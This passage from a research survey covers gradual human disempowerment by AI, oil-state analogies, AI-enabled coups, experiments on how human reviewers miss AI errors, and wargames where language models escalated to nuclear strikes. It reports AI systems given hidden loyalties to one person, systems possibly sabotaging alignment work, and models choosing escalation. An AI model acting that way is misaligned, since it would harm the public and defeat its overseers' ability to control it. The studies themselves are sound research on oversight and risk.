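**People will be unable to reverse the process.** Sienicki and Sienicki note that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. Institutions that automate decisions and later take them back, as Ford did with its quality checks, are evidence against the premise. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the conference version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that the outcome could be human extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to flourish and would no longer be able to claim it. This is the least supported step in the argument. Keeping people alive could cost a very rich economy little, and for extinction to follow, whoever controlled that economy would have to be unwilling to pay even that.

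### States that live on oil

Nobody has yet observed a state that needs no workers, but rentier states need them less than other states do because they live on income from a resource such as oil. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future AI economy with these states. A rentier government has less to gain from educating its people, and people who pay little tax have less to bargain with. Because AI keeps improving while oil runs out, Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect.

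They also suggest that the curse would be taking hold if other countries came to rely on AI companies for revenue the way Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's government revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. In the average rich country, taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022.

Some authors overstate how well the record of oil states supports the comparison. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use early, before governments lose interest in their citizens, states that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is badly wrong for Oman, at least. Drago and Laine themselves quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, had a long-serving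 autocrat, and later earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from resources. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births to 9, while the rate in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

Norway did better than either. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each resident. But Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

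Statistical studies disagree about whether resource wealth makes countries more authoritarian. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries back to 1800 in a 2011 study and found no general tendency for it to do so. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over the oil companies and began to keep the profits. If they are right, the harm came when rulers received the money directly, as the theory predicts. Oil can also hurt a country in ways that have no bearing on AI. EBSCO's *Resource curse* describes "Dutch disease", in which an export boom draws labour away from other industries and raises domestic prices. Slow growth in an oil state is therefore weak evidence that its rulers have stopped caring about their people.

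The record seems to support the modest claim that income that does not depend on citizens makes it easier for a state to neglect them, and that good institutions can prevent this if they exist before the income arrives. It provides no test of the full claim, which is about states that do not need their citizens at all, because even Saudi Arabia needs soldiers, police and clerks, and Norway gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil.

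Eibl and Hertog explain Oman's generosity by fear. Its sultan faced an armed rebellion, and they argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when a revolt could plausibly succeed. The same idea appears in *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a formal model of capitalism that does not discuss AI. Its elite gives the population just enough to make revolt not worth the risk. In a stripped-down version, the smallest sufficient payment is

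T = q × (Y − D)

where q is the chance that a revolt succeeds, Y is national income, and D is what the fighting would destroy.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a revolt succeeds (q) | 50% | 5% |
| National income (Y) | 100 | 200 |
| Destroyed in the fighting (D) | 40 | 40 |
| Smallest payment that prevents revolt (T) | 30 | 8 |

With these invented numbers, the country becomes twice as rich and its people receive about a quarter of what they did before. Drago and Laine expect something like this, because surveillance would reveal plots early and armed drones would defeat uprisings. *Crisis without Collapse* concedes a weakness in the model, which is that its elite never miscalculates, so revolutions never happen in it as they do in the real world. Rulers who are unsure of q would have reason to pay more than the minimum.

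### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

The value of q depends heavily on whether soldiers will fire. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that seizing or keeping power illegally has always required help from many people, who could refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Refusal does not always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the army replaced him and the crackdown went ahead.

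If an unlawful order needs 20 military units to carry it out, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12 percent (0.9^20). If copies of one AI model run all 20 units, they will probably all decide alike, which raises the chance of full obedience to 90 percent. The exact figures mean little, because real units watch one another before they choose and a coup can succeed without all of them. The important factor is the number of independent decisions needed to carry out an order.

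Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove those decisions. A head of state or a chief executive could openly build AI systems that are loyal to one person. Someone could hide such a loyalty inside systems that appear to serve everybody, and those systems might pass it on to the models they help to build. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the AI that is best at cyberattacks, weapons design and strategy. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to assist a coup, outsiders to inspect the systems for hidden loyalties, and armed forces to buy from several independent suppliers. If this worked, having the same model in all 20 units would help the public, since a model that refuses unlawful orders would refuse them in every unit at once.

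*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI lacks the loyalty and willingness to sacrifice that strong states rely on, hackers can turn it against the regime, and it will leave many citizens idle and angry. This is a serious objection as long as AI systems remain unreliable. But it should not reassure the public much, because when a ruler loses control of AI weapons, no one else gains it.

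A coup is intentional, whereas *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents contributing and no single defining event. A coup has plotters whom the law can punish and may be over in days, while gradual disempowerment may take decades and break no law. A coup also leaves a few people with more control, whereas full gradual disempowerment leaves everyone without it, including presidents and chief executives. Gradual disempowerment could still make a coup easier, because an army that has replaced most of its soldiers to save money has also removed most of the people who might refuse to take part.

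### Advice from aligned AI

Davidson also wrote the most detailed critique of gradual disempowerment, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he calls rough notes. He doubts that leaders would drift into powerlessness if honest and very capable AI advisers told them where they were heading. Ordinary people could have such advisers too, and AI representatives to look after their political interests. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

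Kulveit replied by asking whom the AI would be aligned with. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, the officials nominally in charge may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship. One of his co-authors added that leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic, and in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even when each system is aligned with its user and developer. A commenter on a LessWrong post of the same title disagreed, arguing that corrigible AI, which accepts correction from people, would solve this problem.

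Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view. Companies might stop selling AI that is honest about the harm the companies do, and customers might prefer AI that flatters them. Each group would then adopt beliefs that justified what it was already doing. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought companies would want honest AI for their own use.

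The reply about good advice seems strong for a president but weaker for a voter. A president can act on a warning, while a voter needs millions of others to act too, through institutions that may by then have little reason to listen.

### Owners, voters and kings

Davidson objects on economic grounds that people would lose their wages but keep their property. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition between them should push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Owners would also remain the customers, so companies would have to make what people want.

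Kulveit and co-authors replied that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and the state is one of the institutions that may drift. They added that losing one's savings is far more damaging for someone who can't work. One co-author also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. As for customers, Kulveit argued that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it can influence people far richer than themselves.

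Ownership is also very uneven. In Britain the workers with the highest incomes hold the most wealth and depend least on wages, according to research described in Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* Davidson's argument may therefore show that some people would keep their power, but it does not show that most would, as he acknowledges.

Kulveit compared future human owners to the British monarch. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how much they collect or how it is spent. One reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne in a revolution, and later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. On this reading, the history of monarchy resembles a violent takeover more than a gradual loss of control. Monarchs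 did keep their legal title after losing the power behind it, but their history doesn't show that such a loss goes unnoticed.

### Seeing it coming

A slow process leaves time to respond. Davidson argues that people will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it has begun, and that much of the work on it can wait until then. A few governments and AI companies would have to agree on a response. Because they deal with each other repeatedly, each can punish the others for cheating, which can make cooperation stable, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

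A co-author objected that cooperation creates a gain the parties must divide, and there is no obviously correct way to divide it. Some leaders might also knowingly accept a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI systems take over. Once a few accept, the other leaders have to keep up with them.

People also need to be able to see the trend. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, proposes measuring it by counting "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a matter, so there are ten smallest decisive coalitions, all of them human. If AI systems take two seats, only one of the ten is still entirely human. If they take a third, they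 can outvote the remaining people.

Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. People can also lose influence because fewer of them take part in decisions, or because AI chooses which options reach them. The last change would be easy to miss, since all five members of the committee would still be voting. In the model, the process ends when a single smallest coalition decides everything. That coalition could be one AI system or one dictator, so the measure shows that people have lost influence but not by which route. The model helps make the trend visible, but it does not predict that any of this will happen. Davidson's plan to respond later depends on somebody watching for the trend.

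### Whether it is a separate danger

Davidson's broadest objection is that gradual disempowerment is not a separate problem, because it reduces to either misalignment, where AI systems fail to serve the people they work for, or concentration of power, where they serve a few people at the expense of the rest. Kulveit answers that this depends on what "aligned" means. An AI system that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts tolerably well is aligned in the usual sense, and he thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with systems like that. The problem would vanish only if "aligned" meant something close to "serves all of humanity wisely", and then mostly by definition.

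Davidson also argues that systems in between, which don't seek power but don't quite serve people either, would not last, because companies could set millions of them to work on alignment. Within a few years, the systems would either fix the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work. This assumes that companies would pay for the research and use the results even when a less aligned system earned more. One of the paper's authors expects the trade-off between alignment and earnings to be severe.

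A reader of *The intelligence curse* on LessWrong had a different complaint, about which danger would arrive first. The reader thought that AI able to run an entire economy could already get rid of people, which made lost jobs a minor worry.

The classification matters less to most people than to researchers. Davidson accepts that market competition and cultural change could strip the majority of influence while a small elite kept its own, without anyone in that elite planning it. Carvalho also sees the main conflict as between humans, and fears that elites who no longer need the public will dismantle public education and see no reason to pay for a basic income. In either case, most citizens could no longer correct the institutions that govern them. The classification still matters for choosing a remedy, because aligning AI more closely with its owner's wishes does not prevent a concentration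 of power.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether a peaceful loss of human power would be bad. He compared it to the aristocracy's loss of influence in the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the aristocrats' power passed to other people, and their descendants could vote alongside everyone else. Davidson also argues that if AI systems were truly aligned and wiser than people, refusing to hand decisions to them could be a serious mistake. Neither argument is a reason to doubt that people could lose control.

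## Experiments on people who supervise machines

If an AI system's recommendations need a person's approval, that person controls the system only to the extent that she notices its errors. Researchers have spent decades measuring how often people notice such errors.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described what happens to the operators of industrial plants when computers take over the routine work. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, such as intervening when something goes wrong. These tasks are rare and hard, and an operator who mostly watches a screen no longer gets the daily practice that would prepare her for them. Bainbridge feared that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running the plants by hand, and that their successors would never have those skills.

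Bainbridge also cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making them write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good way to check its decisions one by one, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

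Her paper is an argument about process control, supported by examples. Loan officers have more time than operators facing a failing reactor, and they can read the files themselves. Experiments are needed to find out whether they catch the AI's mistakes.

### What a reviewer lets through

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations on benefit claims and 5 percent of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 30 percent of the 50 errors, so she stops 15 and lets 35 through. She also wrongly rejects 2 percent of the 950 good recommendations, or 19. The agency makes 54 mistakes, compared with 50 if it had followed every recommendation.

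She may still be worth employing. If approving a bad recommendation does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, her 15 catches outweigh her 19 false alarms. The number of errors that get through is

N × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of recommendations, e is the AI's error rate, and c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches.

| Recommendations (N) | AI error rate (e) | Catch rate (c) | Errors caught | Errors let through |
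|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 30% | 15 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 30% | 150 | 350 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 10% | 50 | 450 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 1 | 9 |

If the volume rises tenfold, so do the errors that get through, even if the reviewer stays just as careful. Without help, she will probably catch a smaller share of them as well. In the last row, the AI has improved and the reviewer has largely stopped expecting mistakes. Only nine errors get through, about a quarter of the original number, but she now stops one in 1,000 recommendations. She has almost no control left, and the agency might discover this only if the AI got worse.

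In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer and its sources from CORA, an assistant that uses a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

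The paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5 percent). Physicians using CORA ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions it got wrong (34 percent), and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 it got right. Physicians with CORA therefore made 128 errors, compared with 215 for physicians alone and 92 for CORA alone.

In all 31 cases where a physician caught an error by CORA, the physician's own first answer had been right. In the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA both started out wrong, no physician corrected the error. Reviewers seem unlikely to catch errors they would have made themselves.

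### Identifying aircraft in seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a simplified military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

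People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they find out more. Harder images raised the rate of changed answers by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by about 1.7.

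These rates include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure willingness to defer rather than error. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated deference from error. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent.

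Those percentages are lower because they include the many rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8 percent of the time and civilians 18 percent. The cadets were no more willing than the civilians to accept correct advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were volunteers who took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. They also started out better at the task, scoring 77 percent in the practice rounds compared with the civilians' 52 percent. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not randomly assign people to West Point.

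### Doctors, bankers and recruiters

Professionals can make serious mistakes even in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the very experienced.

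A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 found a smaller effect with a real language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the other group, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The course did not fully protect them from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

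A reviewer can also fail without deferring much to the AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some received advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality. Others received advice from a system that strongly favoured men, and were warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

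In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that professionals followed fair and biased AI advice equally often, in 55 percent of cases. Random choices would match the AI's advice about half the time, so this rate does not suggest blind obedience. But to guard against discrimination, the professionals would have needed to be more suspicious of the biased advice. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, and some professionals overrode it to suit their own preferences.

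### Time pressure

If haste makes reviewers careless, an institution could restore some control by giving them more time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone first and with AI advice two weeks later, with a time limit on half of the images. AI advice improved their estimates on average, but in about 7 percent of cases they abandoned a correct judgement after receiving wrong advice.

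The time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, and their errors were larger when the AI misled them. With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise in reversals. Some earlier studies found that people under time pressure relied more on automation, while others found that they relied on it less.

The evidence on workload is more consistent. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies in aviation, medicine and the military. They concluded that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to attend to. Having other tasks is different from having a deadline, but many real reviewers have both.

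### When people and AI do better together

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that people and AI together usually don't do better than the better of the two alone, which makes it harder to decide whether to keep a human reviewer. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

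Their earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found a similar shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations with mostly older kinds of AI. Combining people with AI tended to reduce performance on decision tasks and improve it when the person alone was better than the AI. Results in both meta-analyses vary widely between tasks, so the averages cannot predict how any particular office will fare. The newer one also relies on AI agents having read the papers correctly, which the researchers checked by hand for only 30 papers at each stage.

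Medical trials with language models mostly fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76 percent with a language model and 74 percent without one, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial from the same year in which physicians improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

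This gives institutions a reason to remove the reviewer, and competition strengthens it. Removing the reviewer is sometimes sensible. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches, because manual corrections make crashes more likely. The pilot still monitors the launch and remains responsible for it. But even when removing the reviewer improves average accuracy, the institution still has to decide who will watch for new kinds of failure and who will be responsible for them.

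People seem to add most when they know something the AI does not. *Second Opinions* compared borrowers at the online lender LendingClub who had identical credit profiles, and found that human reviewers' changes to interest rates predicted defaults more accurately than the AI's assessment alone. In a field experiment at a large European savings bank, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) found that giving a human banker the final say over AI investment advice did not make the advice worse.

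Giving people the final say can reduce profit, though. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese small-business lender that let AI decide alone until mid-2023, then gave loan officers the final say. On loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes increased profit in 52 percent of cases but reduced it on average by about 0.5 percent of the amount lent.

The officers did better when they used information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether a borrower's family would help. They did worse when applications were complex, when personal connections were involved and, to a small extent, when they were likely to be tired. The study used company records rather than an experiment, and the profit under the AI's terms is an estimate. The lender had brought officers back partly because the AI was rejecting too many customers, so profit per loan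 may understate their value.

Chen and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta on trade credit, in which a supplier lets a customer pay later. Lenders with more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendation reduced credit risk more than lenders with less. This suggests that, at least in trade credit, a reviewer needs real discretion to be useful.

Groups can also benefit from combining people and AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models. People and AI made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. But mistakes cancel only if the judgements are at least partly independent, and a reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer is no longer judging independently.

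### From the laboratory to the job

Most of these experiments were short, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. The typical West Point cadet spent 12 minutes on the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. Low stakes may make automation bias look worse than it is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 13 studies, nine of which found automation bias. The other four all used experts on tasks that matched their work, whereas many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake.

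Judges, who have a great deal of independence, also defer less than the theory might suggest. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges in one trial followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time, and that other studies found frequent overrides. Deference also does not always grow with time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits.

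But experiments can also understate the problem. Researchers need many errors to measure how often people miss them, so about half of the advice in the aircraft task was wrong, as were three of the six altered recommendations in Pakistan. Real systems may err far less often, which makes each error harder to spot. A reviewer who has just approved 2,000 good recommendations is probably less alert than a physician on her sixth test case. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

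An afternoon's experiment also provides no evidence about deskilling, which researchers have looked for in doctors after months of AI use, or about the workloads of wartime targeting. It can't show what happens to an employee who keeps saying no, either. In follow-up interviews, participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

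Most of the experiments also test only whether people accept wrong advice. People can also fail to act because the system never raised an alarm, which researchers call an error of omission. For example, if software filters out an important file, an intelligence analyst never sees it and has no advice to reject.

### What improves review

Experience helps, but not enough to make review reliable. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions better than the least experienced, and Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. The evidence that training in AI helps is weaker, because neither the West Point study nor the trial in Pakistan compared otherwise similar people with and without the training.

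Explanations have mixed effects. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which some loan evaluators could see the main reasons for an AI's recommendation. These evaluators did not disagree with the AI much more often, but they chose better cases to override, especially where its reasons seemed to contradict each other. The evaluators and the AI together did better than either alone, and rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving many more risky ones. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

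In the CORA experiment, sources helped physicians when the suggested answer was right and misled them when it was wrong. Physicians who had been wrong adopted a correct suggestion in 77 percent of cases when they thought a source supported it, compared with 34 percent when they saw no support. Physicians who had been right gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported a wrong suggestion, compared with 2 of 25 otherwise, a large difference, though based on few cases.

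*AI Consilium* describes another experiment, in which visual explanations failed to remove the harm from biased AI advice. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem from scratch, which may account for the disagreement. A reviewer can quickly see that a loan recommendation contradicts itself, but checking whether a medical source supports a diagnosis may take almost as much knowledge as making the diagnosis.

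*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before they see its recommendation. This keeps their first judgement independent, but they may still abandon it afterwards, as happened among the CORA physicians and the participants in the aircraft task, who all answered first. It also requires the reviewer to do the whole job herself, and saving that labour is often why the institution bought the system.

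A simpler step is to make disagreement easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. An office that lets staff approve a recommendation with one click but requires a written justification to reject it should expect more approvals. Dividing the work may also help. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they warn that the division may not have caused the better results.

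Managers could also plant known errors among the recommendations to keep reviewers alert. The experiments in Germany and Pakistan used planted errors to measure automation bias, but they do not show whether regular exposure to such errors would reduce it. Bainbridge thought artificially raising a computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people performed worse with computer help because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

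Planted errors also let an institution estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch, since it normally sees the errors they stop but not the ones they miss. If a manager plants 20 errors and the reviewer finds 6, her catch rate is probably between 12 and 54 percent, a range too wide to be much use. With 200 planted errors and 60 found, the range narrows to between about 24 and 37 percent. The manager must remove the planted errors that the reviewer misses before anyone acts on them.

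## Simulations in which AI systems command forces or trade

A reviewer who misses most of an AI system's errors in effect leaves the decision to the system. Researchers have therefore studied what AI systems do when they make the decisions themselves. Researchers cannot test this in a real war, so they use wargames, in which players act as governments or commanders in an invented crisis. To study trade, they build artificial markets.

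### One model running eight nations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional nations with partly conflicting goals over 14 days. In each run, one language model played all eight nations. Each day every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model (always GPT-3.5) described the consequences. The prompts said that actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in all.

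They sorted actions into six levels of severity, x, and gave each a score of

2^x − 4

A peace offer (level 1) scores −2 and a nuclear strike (level 6) scores 60, so it takes 30 peace offers to cancel out one strike. On this measure, all five models escalated at the start, and none became significantly more peaceful later. In some runs the score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in these jumps.

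The models differed greatly in how often they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. Nuclear strikes made up between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7 percent for a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

All five models are now obsolete, and the results also depended on the settings. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the calm scenario with one small model from the French company Mistral. Lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is, from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. In a separate test with the temperature unchanged, telling the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear strikes.

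Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a careful user can make a model much less aggressive with little effort, but a careless or aggressive user can presumably make it more aggressive just as easily. They also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the less aggressive nations achieved their other goals, and a nation that never acts would score well on their scale.

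### The same crisis with human experts

Escalation scores are hard to interpret without a human baseline. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same game to 214 national-security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models, which played 80 games in each configuration. The players advised a US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the second of two moves, they had to respond to an incident in which an American AI weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members.

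The game offered 21 actions. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, differences were harder to detect. The models were more warlike than the experts in only some of their choices. In the first move, all three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets.

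Human and AI teams differed more when they began with restraint. Among teams that de-escalated in the first move, 65 percent of human teams took aggressive action in the second, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4, 85 percent for GPT-3.5 and 86 percent for GPT-4o.

When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often. Telling the models that every member of a team was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change what the team did. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when prompted to argue, so a government that used these models to rehearse a debate among its advisers would have learned little about how real advisers disagree.

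### Nuclear crises in 2026

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer game with newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash). Two models each commanded a nuclear-armed superpower and moved at the same time. Each turn, a model announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

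In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25 percent of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and the accident rule escalated its choice.

Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but with a deadline it used them in every game and won 75 percent. Payne points out that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

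The 95 percent figure attracted attention, but it reflects the design of the game as much as the behavior of the models. Every game ended with a winner, and in some scenarios a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again, so making a concession mostly brought defeat closer.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game with fewer such pressures. Two nuclear-armed nations in a border dispute set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times and do not know whether the self-set goals or the free-form moves explain the difference from Payne's results.

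Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*: models learn from a literature that covers coercion and nuclear strategy far more than backing down. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could have learned mostly escalatory ways to win and still use them only when told to win. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that AI-run games most often ended in stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining, and that nuclear use usually stayed limited.

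### Hundreds of thousands of answers

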